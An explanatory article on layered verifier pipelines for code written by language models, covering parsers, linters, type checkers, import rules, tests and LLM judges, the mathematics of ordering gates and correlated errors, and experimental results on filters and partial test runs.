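# Layered verifier pipelines for code written by language models

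## What a layered verifier pipeline is

A layered verifier pipeline is an ordered set of automatic checks that a piece of code must pass before a team accepts it. A typical pipeline for Python code runs a parser, a linter and a type checker, then checks the code against rules about which parts of the program may use which others, and finally runs tests. Some teams add a language model at the end as a reviewer. Most pipelines stop at the first failure. The pipeline returns either "accept", or "reject" with the name of the failed check and its error message.

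Software teams ran checks like these on each other's code for decades before language models wrote any. But a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs tools in a loop until it finishes a task) produces code faster than anyone can read it, so teams leave more of the decision to the pipeline. Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently*, a tutorial updated in September 2026, has the reader run the linter ruff, the type checker mypy, the security scanner bandit and the test runner pytest before looking by hand for logic bugs and missing edge cases.

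How reliable an "accept" is depends on the errors the checks make. A check or a whole pipeline can let faulty code through (a false accept) or block correct code (a false reject). It is easy to avoid just one of these errors, since a pipeline can avoid false rejects by running no checks, or false accepts by rejecting everything.

### A refund function in five versions

Suppose a small online shop's Python code has three layers, which are separate from the pipeline's layers. Web handlers receive customers' requests, services apply the business rules, and a database package stores the payments. Only the services may use the database. In one sentence, a developer asks a model for a refund function that pays back a given percentage of a payment, rounds half a cent up, and never refunds more than the customer paid. The model returns five candidates, each with one fault.

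- **A** lacks a closing bracket.
- **B** imports a package for rounding money, and no such package exists.
- **C** computes the right amount, but does it inside a web handler that queries the database directly.
- **D** uses Python's built-in `round`, which takes an exact half to the nearest even number. A quarter of 4.90 is 122.5 cents, so D pays back 122 cents where the shop wants 123.
- **E** refuses any single refund above 100% but ignores earlier refunds. A customer who paid 50.00 can claim 60% twice and walk off with 60.00.

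The shop has two tests for this function. A developer wrote the one for rounding. The model wrote the one for the limit from the same sentence as in E and misread it the same way, so the test makes two refunds of 60% and expects both to succeed.

### What each check takes in, and what it cannot detect

A parser checks a program's text against the language's grammar and returns either a tree of the program's structure or a syntax error with a line number. Candidate A fails at this step. Candidate B passes because its import line is grammatical, and the grammar doesn't specify which packages exist. Code that parses may still fail to start. The documentation for Python's *ast* module gives the example of `return 42` on its own, which parses but doesn't compile because a return statement must be inside a function.

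A linter checks code against a list of rules about likely errors and style, and reports each line that breaks one. It misses any fault that no rule covers. Pylint, a Python linter, covers B's fault with the rule *import-error / E0401*, which fires when Pylint cannot import a module. The rule also fires when a real package isn't installed on the machine running Pylint, which is a false reject.

Mistakes like B's are common enough to matter. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Anyone can later register one of these names and publish malware under it, and a check that the package exists will then pass the import. Outsiders registered about 1% of the invented names within six months.

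A type checker checks, without running the code, whether each operation suits the kind of value it receives. It uses the code and the programmer's type hints, such as a note that `percent` is a whole number. The front page of mypy, a type checker for Python, shows a program that asks the user for a number and adds 1 to it. Mypy reports an error because the user's input arrives as text. A refund function that took its percentage straight from a web form would fail in the same way. D passes because 122 and 123 are both whole numbers. Type checkers overlap only partly with linters. According to the documentation of Ruff, a linter, a type checker will find certain errors that Ruff misses.

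The outcome also depends on the tools' settings. If the linter had not rejected B, mypy would have reported the missing package, but it would then have given everything from that package the type `Any`, which is compatible with every other type, and so stopped checking the lines that use it. In a project that has switched on `ignore_missing_imports`, mypy would not even report the missing package, and B would go undetected until a test tried to load it.

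An architecture rule limits how the parts of a codebase may depend on each other. The commonest kind is an import-boundary rule, which takes in a record of which module imports which and reports every forbidden link. Import Linter, a Python tool for this, calls its rules contracts. The one that stops C follows the pattern in Import Linter's *Protected modules*:

```
[importlinter:contract:database-access]
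name = Only services may import the database
type = protected
protected_modules =
    shop.database
allowed_importers =
    shop.services
```

Two other Import Linter contract types can give the wrong result for the shop, though both look suitable. The *Layers* contract stops lower layers from importing higher ones but lets the top layer import everything beneath it, so C passes. A team with a rule called "layers" in its pipeline could easily believe that C was impossible. The *Forbidden* contract can stop C by banning the handlers from importing the database. By default it also counts indirect imports, so it rejects the approved route from handler to service to database unless the developer sets `allow_indirect_imports`.

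Import rules also can't detect what code does when it runs, and code can get around them in some ways. For example, Grimp, a library that builds import graphs for Python, records that a program imports an outside package but not what that package imports.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. The test oracle is whatever determines the correct output; in the rounding test, it is the number 123 that a developer typed in. D fails because that developer picked an amount with half a cent in it. It would have passed on a quarter of 4.00. Tests don't check inputs that nobody tried, and they can miss whole features. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes this happening in open-source projects. Some model-written changes passed every test without containing the intended fix, because no test checked for it, so the study had two PhD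 students inspect changes by hand.

E is a different problem because a test does check the limit, but its oracle is wrong. The function and the generated test (a test written by a language model) came from the same reading of the same description, so they agree, and twenty more tests from that reading would agree too. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on martinfowler.com, says that no check can establish correctness when the human never clearly specified what they wanted. It also says that people who give their agents a lot of freedom trust generated tests more than is justified so far.

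The remaining check is the LLM judge, a language model that receives the change, usually with the task description, and approves or rejects it with reasons. It is the only one of these checks that compares the code directly with the description, so it has some chance of catching E. But if it reads the sentence about the limit the same way the first model did, it will approve E. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other weaknesses, including that a model is lenient towards its own output and that the same judge may score identical outputs differently on different runs.

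An LLM judge that only reads also has to infer what happened when the program ran. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 tasks that agents had carried out in desktop software. Hard-coded checks of the application's final state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while an LLM judge working from screenshots and the agent's log matched it on 95. Grading screenshots is quite different from reviewing code, so the gap may not be the same size for code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) keeps the judge in an advisory role, so its approval cannot override a rejection by a mechanical check.

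Without a judge, the five refund functions fare as follows.

| Candidate | Parser | Linter | Type checker | Import rule | Tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing bracket | fail | not run | not run | not run | not run | reject |
| B: invented package | pass | fail | not run | not run | not run | reject |
| C: handler calls database | pass | pass | pass | fail | not run | reject |
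| D: wrong rounding | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | reject |
| E: refunds exceed payment | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | accept |

### Flaky tests

The table assumes that a check gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, as parsers and type checkers generally do. Afoud and Wu (2026) caution in *VReAct* that determinism guarantees only repeatability, because a deterministic check will miss any fault its rule does not cover, every time it runs.

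Tests often lack even the repeatability. A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same code. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, define it by running a test $n$ times and scoring each run $r_i$ as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a crash or a timeout. The test is flaky if

$$0 < \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i < n.$$

They had two models extend the test suites of four database systems, and the generated tests were flaky slightly more often than the existing ones. In 72 of the 115 flaky tests they inspected, the cause was an assumption about order. A test for the shop would have this fault if it made two refunds, fetched them from the database and expected the older one first, although the query didn't specify an order. The models also copied flakiness from their examples. When the researchers planted a flaky assertion in the existing tests, it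 appeared in about two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

A flaky test causes false rejects when it fails on correct code. It can also cause false accepts when it fails on faulty code and someone reruns it until it passes. Running each new test several times and discarding those with inconsistent results removes some flaky tests, but can miss those that rarely fail. Berndt and colleagues describe an earlier system that used five runs. A test that fails once in twenty runs on average will pass all five about 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$).

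### The fail-fast loop

A program that runs the checks in order needs only a few lines:

```
verify(code, checks):
    warnings = []
    for check in checks:            # usually cheapest first
        problems = check.run(code)
        if problems is empty:
            continue
        if check.is_gate:
            return REJECT, check.name, problems, warnings
        warnings.add(problems)
    return ACCEPT, warnings
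```

The line with `is_gate` separates two kinds of check. A gate blocks code that fails it, while any other check only adds a warning and lets the code continue. An LLM judge can be a gate in this sense, although Afoud and Wu reserve the word for deterministic checks. They do insist that a separate controller enforce verdicts, so that the model under review cannot ignore a rejection.

Whether a check should be a gate depends largely on how often it rejects correct code. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applied 29 static checks, which read code without running it, to control programs written by a model. In one run, a security check kept issuing warnings from the seventh iteration on, only because it did not recognise names defined inside nested helper functions. These false warnings were just a nuisance, but if the check had been a gate, it would have wrongly blocked each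 of those programs.

The early `return` makes the loop fail-fast, so no gate runs after one fails. The fast checks come first because rejecting code early avoids running the slow ones. *LLM4VV* (2024) used this design on test programs for compilers. It compiled each file, executed it, and then gave it to an LLM judge, stopping if the file failed a stage. A later paper under the same title, *LLM4VV* (2025), lists as an advantage that the judge only has to read code that has already passed the automatic stages.

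The alternative is run-all, in which every check that can run does, and the developer gets all the failures together. A type checker, for example, cannot run if the parser has produced no tree. pre-commit, a common tool for running checks before a programmer saves a change to the project's history, works this way unless the user sets `fail_fast` to true. Run-all is also better for measuring a pipeline, because a fail-fast log doesn't show whether code rejected by one check would have passed the later ones. To measure its pipeline's accuracy, *LLM4VV* recorded the compiler's result, the execution result and the judge's opinion for every file.

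Real tools mix these modes. *vallm*, a tool on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, checks model-written code in four tiers: syntax and imports in milliseconds, complexity and security in seconds, then an LLM judge, then regression tests that take minutes. An error in the first tier stops the run. Within that tier, though, the sample report on the project's page lists both a syntax error and a missing module for the same file, which is run-all behaviour. The final verdict of "pass", "review" or "fail" depends on a weighted score, so a poor result from a later check doesn't necessarily block the code. The page gives the tool's speed but not its rate of false accepts.

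### Three uses of a verdict

One use of the pipeline is choosing among candidates. A system generates many versions of a function with a model, runs the pipeline on each and keeps one that passes. False rejects do little harm as long as some correct version passes. False accepts do a lot of harm because the system can keep an incorrect version, as when the pipeline picks E from the five refund functions.

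A second use is repair, where the error message goes back to the coding agent for another attempt, so the wording of the message matters as much as the verdict. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends linter messages that include instructions for the fix, and for C that might be "handlers may not import `shop.database`; call the refund service instead". Fail-fast can be slow here, because the agent needs at least three rounds to receive all the error messages for a candidate with faults at three gates. A false reject prompts the agent to change correct code.

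A repair loop also needs a rule for giving up. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) says each loop should end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and should never count an exhausted budget as success. Of fifty publicly shared loops that Macedo classified by hand, thirty-five relied mainly on a deterministic check or a written rule, and eleven on a model's judgment.

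The third use is blocking a merge, the step that adds a change to the shared codebase. The checks run on the team's continuous integration (CI) servers, which build and test every proposed change, so a change is checked even if the agent skipped the checks on its own machine. A false reject wastes some of a developer's time, while a false accept lets a faulty change reach customers. If that change is E, the shop starts losing money on refunds.

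The same checks may need different settings for different uses, because errors have different consequences in each. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a verifier that examines a record of the program's run. It returns "insecure" if the program crashed with a memory error or any of 21 detectors fires, "secure" if there is positive evidence of harmless behaviour, and "uncertain" otherwise. During repair, an LLM judge settles the uncertain cases, because a round without a verdict is wasted. When the verdict serves as a reward for training a model, the system leaves the judge out, because a false accept would reward the model for writing insecure code.

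## The mathematics of ordering and combining checks

When code has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects how much time and compute they take, but not which code is accepted. How far an acceptance can be trusted depends on the checks' error rates and on whether their errors occur on the same code.

### The cheapest order

Suppose gate $i$ takes $c_i$ seconds and rejects a share $r_i$ of the candidates that reach it. If the gates are independent, meaning that passing one has no bearing on the chance of passing another, the expected cost per candidate of a fail-fast sequence is

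$$C = c_1 + (1-r_1)\,c_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\,c_3 + \dots$$

The fastest order sorts the gates by $c_i/r_i$, a gate's running time per rejection, smallest first. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits the rule to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who found it independently. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes the same problem in manufacturing, where an item must pass a series of inspections and the first failure ends the process. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) gives "pipelined filter ordering" and "satisficing search" as other names for versions of the problem.

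The proof swaps two neighbours. Let $P$ be the chance that a candidate reaches a neighbouring pair of gates, $i$ and $j$. Running $i$ first costs $P\,(c_i + (1-r_i)c_j)$, and running $j$ first costs $P\,(c_j + (1-r_j)c_i)$. The difference is

$$P\,(r_j c_i - r_i c_j),$$

which is negative exactly when $c_i/r_i < c_j/r_j$. So the gate with the smaller ratio should go first. The swap changes nothing else, because the earlier gates run as before and a candidate gets past the pair with probability $(1-r_i)(1-r_j)$ either way. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping such pairs lowers the cost until the whole list is sorted. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses the same argument for finding the one faulty component in a broken system.

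Here is the rule applied to four gates with invented but plausible figures.

| Gate | Cost | Rejects | Cost per rejection | Chance of running | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.01 s | 1% | 1 s | 100% | 0.01 s |
| Import rules | 1 s | 5% | 20 s | 99% | 0.99 s |
| Linter | 2 s | 3% | 67 s | 94% | 1.88 s |
| Tests | 60 s | 50% | 120 s | 91% | 54.74 s |

The total is about 57.6 s per candidate, compared with 63.0 s for run-all. The reduction is only 9% because the three fast gates together stop only 9% of candidates before the tests. Even a bad order, with the tests straight after the parser, takes only 60.9 s.

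Splitting the tests saves far more time. Suppose the quick tests take 5 s and reject 40% of candidates, and the other tests take 55 s and reject a sixth of what remains, so the suite still rejects half overall. The quick tests take 12.5 s per rejection, so they belong before the import rules, and the expected time drops to 36.8 s.

Placed directly before the full test suite, the linter takes 2 s per candidate and saves an average of 1.8 s (3% of 60 s). A gate saves time overall only if the time it takes per rejection is less than the expected time for all later checks, and here the linter takes 67 s per rejection to avoid 60 s of testing. The sorting rule still puts the linter before the tests, but it assumes that both will run. The linter is worth including only if it finds faults that the tests miss. The rates in the table are close to real ones. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski,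 Roberts and colleagues, 2026), syntax and lint filters removed 1.30% and 2.62% of candidates and took more time than they saved.

### Prerequisites, overlap and start-up time

Some checks can run only after others, as tests can run only on code that parses and, in many languages, builds. Sorting checks by time per rejection can then give a slower order, because a slow check may be worth running early if others depend on it. Say a build takes 20 s and rejects 2%, the tests after it take 60 s and reject 50%, and a separate security scan takes 10 s and rejects 2%. The scan takes 500 s per rejection and the build 1,000 s, so the sort puts the scan first, for an average total of 87.2 s. Treated as one block, the build and tests take an average of 78.8 s and reject 51%, or 155 s per rejection. Running that block before the scan reduces the average total to 83.7 s.

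*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews results on ordering gates when some must run before others. If each gate has at most one direct prerequisite, an efficient algorithm from 1973 finds the order that uses the fewest resources. With arbitrary prerequisites the problem is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for a verifier pipeline, since six gates have only 720 orders and a computer can try them all.

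Overlap between gates matters more. In the refund example, the linter and the type checker can both detect the invented package in candidate B. Once the linter has run, the type checker receives fewer such candidates and its rejection rate falls, so its place in the order should depend on that lower rate. Finding the order that requires the least work is again NP-complete when the gates' results depend on each other, although Ünlüyurt cites an algorithm that requires at most four times the minimum. For a short pipeline, the difficulty is getting data on how each gate behaves on code that the others reject, which is needed to compare the orders.

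Start-up time can also change which grouping of checks is fastest. Suppose each CI job takes 5 s to start and runs all the checks inside it. Four jobs in fail-fast order then take 76.8 s per candidate, while a single job running everything takes 68.0 s. Two jobs, with the three static checks in the first and the tests in the second, take 67.3 s. Ünlüyurt describes this as batch testing, and for gates in series there are algorithms that get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

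All of this work treats a rejection as useful, whether or not it is correct. The same review also covers a smaller set of papers on imperfect tests, which usually add a penalty for wrong results or limit how often they may occur.

### How much an "accept" is worth

Let $q$ be the share of the model's candidates that are correct, $a$ the false-accept rate (the share of faulty code that passes) and $b$ the false-reject rate (the share of correct code that the gate blocks). A share $q(1-b)$ of all candidates is correct and passes, and a share $(1-q)a$ is faulty and passes. So the probability that an accepted candidate is correct is

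$$\frac{q(1-b)}{q(1-b) + (1-q)\,a}.$$

If $q = 0.3$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, then out of 1,000 candidates, the gate passes 285 of the 300 correct ones and 70 of the 700 faulty ones. An accepted candidate is therefore correct with probability 285/355, or 0.80. The same gate would give 0.99 if 95% of the candidates were correct, so the reliability of a pipeline's "accept" depends on the model and the task.

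A second gate that blocks 2% of correct code would pass about 279 of the 285 correct candidates. If it also lets through 10% of the 70 faulty candidates that passed the first gate, the probability that code passing both gates is correct rises to 0.98. If it lets through half of them, the probability is only 0.89. The benefit of the second gate therefore depends on how much it blocks of the faulty code that passed the first, and that share may be much lower than the share it blocks of faulty code in general.

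Each gate multiplies the odds that code is correct by $(1-b)/a$. *Odds Law* (2026) takes logarithms, so that each independent gate adds a fixed amount of evidence. This predicts that the share of faulty code among accepted code shrinks exponentially with the number of independent gates. A gate with $1-b = a$ adds nothing, because it passes correct and faulty code equally often.

False rejects also accumulate, because correct code has to pass every gate. Its chance of passing them all is the product of the $(1-b)$ terms. The two gates above together block 7% of correct code. Ten gates that each block 5% would together block 40% of it, if their errors were independent.

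This matters most when the pipeline blocks merges, and the problem gets worse as models improve. About 2% of the code that the first gate rejects is correct when $q = 0.3$, but this rises to 51% when $q = 0.95$ because there is little faulty code to reject. A team that keeps its old linter rules while its coding agent improves could end up rejecting mostly correct code.

### Why retrying doesn't help

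A system can respond to a rejection by asking the model for another candidate. If each attempt on a task has the same $q$, $a$ and $b$, the first accepted candidate is correct with the probability in the formula above, however many attempts it took. Retrying therefore raises the chance that the system returns a candidate without changing the chance that a returned candidate is correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the gate and much larger test suites to check which accepted solutions were correct. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at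 the time.

Retrying can even make accepted code less likely to be correct, because tasks differ in difficulty. A rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and a larger share of the code accepted on hard tasks is faulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, on HumanEval. Its attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass all correct code and a quarter of faulty code. A single rejection then raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. A solution accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

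Even if computing is free, the system should stop trying at some point. If an accepted fault does as much harm as a correct solution does good, stopping after two attempts is best on the Llama figures. If it does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't try at all. When Stroebl and colleagues measured real outputs with a harm-to-benefit ratio of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. The decline was much slower for some models than for others, and they could not find out why.

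The limit disappears if $a$ is zero, and $a$ is nearly zero for a program that checks mathematical proofs. The limit applies only to fresh attempts. In a repair loop, the error message can raise $q$, but only by helping the agent fix faults that some gate detects.

An average false-accept rate can also hide how errors cluster. Suppose a test suite accepts every faulty candidate on one task in ten and none on the other nine, for an average rate of 0.1. Retrying works perfectly on the nine tasks, but on the tenth the suite passes nearly everything, and with $q = 0.3$ and $b = 0.05$ only 29% of the accepted code is correct. The shop's mistaken test for the refund limit behaves like this, since it passes any function with the same misreading. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a verifier's errors depend on each other within a group of answers to the same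 prompt. (GRPO is a training method that scores such answers against one another.) The study could not fully separate this effect from differences in difficulty between prompts. But if the clustering is real, adding more verifiers and taking a majority vote won't fix it.

### When checks fail together

A second gate might pass half of the faulty code that got past the first, rather than a tenth, if both gates tend to miss the same faults. The classic evidence on shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that these programs would fail independently.

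In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas the individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

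Some of the shared faults were mistakes in reasoning. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with either the middle point or an end point as the vertex of the angle. The specification was clear in both cases. Knight and Leveson reported that all the common faults they had examined involved programs from both universities.

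As a possible explanation, they also suggest that compilers and tests may be best at catching one-off slips, so the remaining faults would tend to be misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, the faults that reach each extra gate are harder to catch than those that reached the gate before it.

The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The issue is relevant again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. A generated test is a partial second version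 of the function, so it can share the function's mistakes, just as two versions of a program can share mistakes.

### Two different checks or one check twice

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended this reasoning from programs to checks. Let $\theta_A(i)$ be the probability that method $A$ misses fault $i$. On average over faults, $A$ misses a share $E[\theta_A]$. If two separate applications of $A$ are independent for any given fault, both miss it with probability $\theta_A(i)^2$, and the average over all faults is

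$$E[\theta_A^2] = E[\theta_A]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta_A) \;\ge\; E[\theta_A]^2.$$

Treating two applications of the same check as independent is too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find. If each fault has a 10% chance of getting past the check, a second application leaves 1% of the faults. If the check instead always misses the same 10% of faults, a second application still leaves 10%. Rerunning a parser on unchanged code is an extreme case, because it always gives the same result.

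For two different methods the average becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance can be negative. If the faults that are hard for $A$ are easy for $B$, the pair does better than two independent checks would.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling programs. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs; 27 students read the code and 36 tested it. In the second program, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one particular fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

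| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Combining the methods was better in both programs, even in the first, where the covariance was slightly positive. These results were calculated from the miss rates of separate people, since nobody did both tasks, and there were only sixteen planted faults. Still, the data support the view that after using one method, it is usually better to spend the next hour on a different one. Littlewood and colleagues prove this for methods that are equally good when used alone, given a suitable definition of "equally good". If one method is much better than the other, using it twice can still be better than combining them.

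A good argument for layering is that a parser, an import rule and a test detect different kinds of fault, so their misses need not coincide. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that each kind of fault has a layer that can catch it. For candidate E, the parser, linter, type checker and import rule all have $\theta = 1$, so the outcome depends entirely on the tests.

### Stacking language-model judges

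*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) applies the same idea to long chains of gates. In its model, each faulty answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a gate. The share of faulty answers that passes $k$ gates is then $E[\alpha^k]$, the average of $\alpha^k$ over all faulty answers. Early gates reject most of the faulty answers with a low $\alpha$, so later gates mostly receive those with a high $\alpha$.

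The table shows the results when half of the answers are correct, a gate passes 30% of faulty answers on average, and two verdicts on the same faulty answer have a correlation of 0.3. In the last column, the gates also reject a third of correct answers on average.

| Gates | Accepted answers correct, if independent | With correlated errors | With correlated errors and false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
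| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

The last column peaks at five gates and falls to 62.3% by twenty. By then, the gates nearly always accept the remaining faulty answers, while the remaining correct answers still have some chance of being rejected at each gate. If the gates never catch 10% of the faults, accuracy in this example cannot exceed 91%, however many gates are added.

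False rejects make accepted candidates less likely to be correct, even if the system can generate a new answer after each rejection. In the earlier example, raising $b$ from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the probability that an accepted candidate is correct from 0.80 to 0.68, however many retries the system makes. Han suggests that false rejects only add time in such a system, but that doesn't follow from the formula for accepted samples.

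The model fits repeated calls to one LLM judge, or several similar judges, much better than it fits a parser followed by tests. Han has so far tested it only on simulated data, but the proposed measurement is simple. It requires collecting faulty answers from the generator in use and having the judge assess each one at least twice. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation. Finding the ceiling takes many more, because five verdicts can hardly distinguish a fault that always passes from one that passes 97% of the time.

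There is real data on panels of judges that vote, which is a different arrangement from gates that must all accept. A common measure, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also uses, converts $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$ into

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of answers, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about two, the best single judge outperformed the panel, and cleverer ways of combining the votes didn't close the gap.

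Using different models as judges reduces the correlation between their errors only somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. If that trend continues, better judges will each miss fewer faults, but the faults they miss will overlap more. None of these three studies shows how strongly judges' errors correlate on code changes.

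Low average correlation is also not the only thing that matters when combining checks. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* argues that average measures can overlook a check whose value lies in a small, identifiable group of cases, such as those where one vote would change the result. An import rule may be such a check, since it is irrelevant to most changes but decides the result for a few.

Some theory leaves out false accepts. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, work out when a network of agents and checkers can settle all parts of a task, assuming that a checker may fail to answer but never certifies something false. They acknowledge the limits of this assumption, giving the example of wrong code that passes every test. Their results are useful for timeouts and crashed test runners, but can't be used to estimate how much accepted code is faulty.

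### What fail-fast hides

In a repair loop, the extra rounds that fail-fast needs can cancel the time it saves. Suppose a candidate breaks an import rule, a lint rule and a test, and the agent fixes every reported fault without adding new ones. With the costs from the earlier example, fail-fast needs three repairs and four passes, which take 1, 3, 63 and 63 s, about 130 s in total. Run-all needs one repair and two passes of 63 s, or 126 s in total. If the candidate breaks only the import rule, fail-fast takes 64 s and run-all still takes 126 s.

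A compromise is to run all the static checks together and start the tests only if every check passes. This takes 129 s and two repairs for the candidate with three faults, and 66 s for the candidate with one. It is close to the better option in both cases, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows how often faults occur together. Kumar and colleagues likewise extend the factory version of the ordering problem to items that go back for rework.

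Stopping at the first failure also distorts the measurement of each layer. Suppose the four-gate pipeline processes 1,000 candidates, and the parser rejects 10, the import rules about 50, the linter 28 and the tests 456. The log doesn't show how many of the linter's 28 rejects the tests would also have caught, because those candidates never reached the tests. The linter might be the only protection against those faults, or it might add nothing but a small delay because the tests would have rejected all 28. If the tests ran first, the linter's count would probably be lower.

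Running the tests on the linter's 28 rejects shows how far the two gates overlap, and takes only 28 minutes of computer time per 1,000 candidates. Someone then has to read the rejects that pass the tests, since some of them will be correct code that the linter blocked by mistake. False accepts are harder to count because code that passes every gate leaves no failure in any log, even under run-all. Estimating $a$ therefore requires a stronger check from outside the pipeline, such as a larger test suite or a careful human reviewer.

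## Experiments on parsers, linters and partial test runs

Orlanski and colleagues compared parsers, linters and shorter test runs with full test suites, and recorded the accuracy and speed of each. They had Qwen 2.5 Coder, a family of small models from 2024, write 128 programs for each problem in four Python benchmarks. These were HumanEval, MBPP, CodeContests (programming-competition problems) and GSM8K (school maths problems, which the model solves by writing a program).

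A filter first dropped candidate programs that didn't parse, had Pylint errors, or failed any of the first few tests. Then a ranker chose one of the remaining programs. The neural ranker was a language model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and it scored each program without running it. A simpler alternative was a majority vote, which picked the program the generator wrote most often. The score, called best-of-64, is the chance that the chosen program is correct when the pipeline receives 64 random candidates.

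The table gives results for CodeContests, the hardest of the four benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter ranker.

| Filter | Choice among the rest | Best-of-64 | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 2.55% | 64,778 |
| None | Neural ranker | 6.34% | 22.53 |
| Syntax | Neural ranker | 6.58% | 25.09 |
| Pylint errors | Neural ranker | 6.60% | 22.64 |
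| First test | Majority vote | 15.72% | 131.73 |
| First ten tests | Majority vote | 17.12% | 120.93 |
| First ten tests | Neural ranker | 18.06% | 65.80 |
| Full test suite | Most tests passed | 20.69% | 2.95 |

Most of the gain comes from the tests. Running ten tests raises the majority vote's score from 2.55% to 17.12%, which is 83% of the full suite's score at 41 times the speed. Replacing the vote with the neural ranker adds less than one point and nearly halves the speed. On HumanEval, the ranker scored lower than the vote after ten tests, at 90.05% compared with 92.46%. It was more useful on CodeContests with the largest generator, where it raised the score from 25.83% to 28.10%.

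The syntax and lint filters hardly changed the score. They removed very few candidates, and the ranker already gave most programs with syntax errors low ranks. Their average rank was 97th out of 128, so they were rarely close to being selected. Programs that failed tests ranked around 65th, and some were near the top because they looked almost exactly like correct ones. A program that divides with `/` where it needs `//` differs from the correct version by one character, but a single test can reveal the error.

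According to the paper's text, these two filters slowed a smaller, 500-million-parameter ranker by a factor of 10.42, but the paper's table doesn't support this. On CodeContests, that ranker processed 52.49 programs a second without a filter, 60.87 with the syntax filter and 47.56 with the lint filter. The largest slowdown across the four benchmarks was 45%, for linting on MBPP. So linting usually took more time than it saved, but parsing did not.

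### What passes ten tests

Ten tests removed 90–97% of the candidates on CodeContests, depending on the generator. The paper measures this share in tokens, so longer programs count for more. In a separate analysis with ten randomly chosen tests, however, the reported "false positive rate" was 60.1% for one generator and 51.2% for another.

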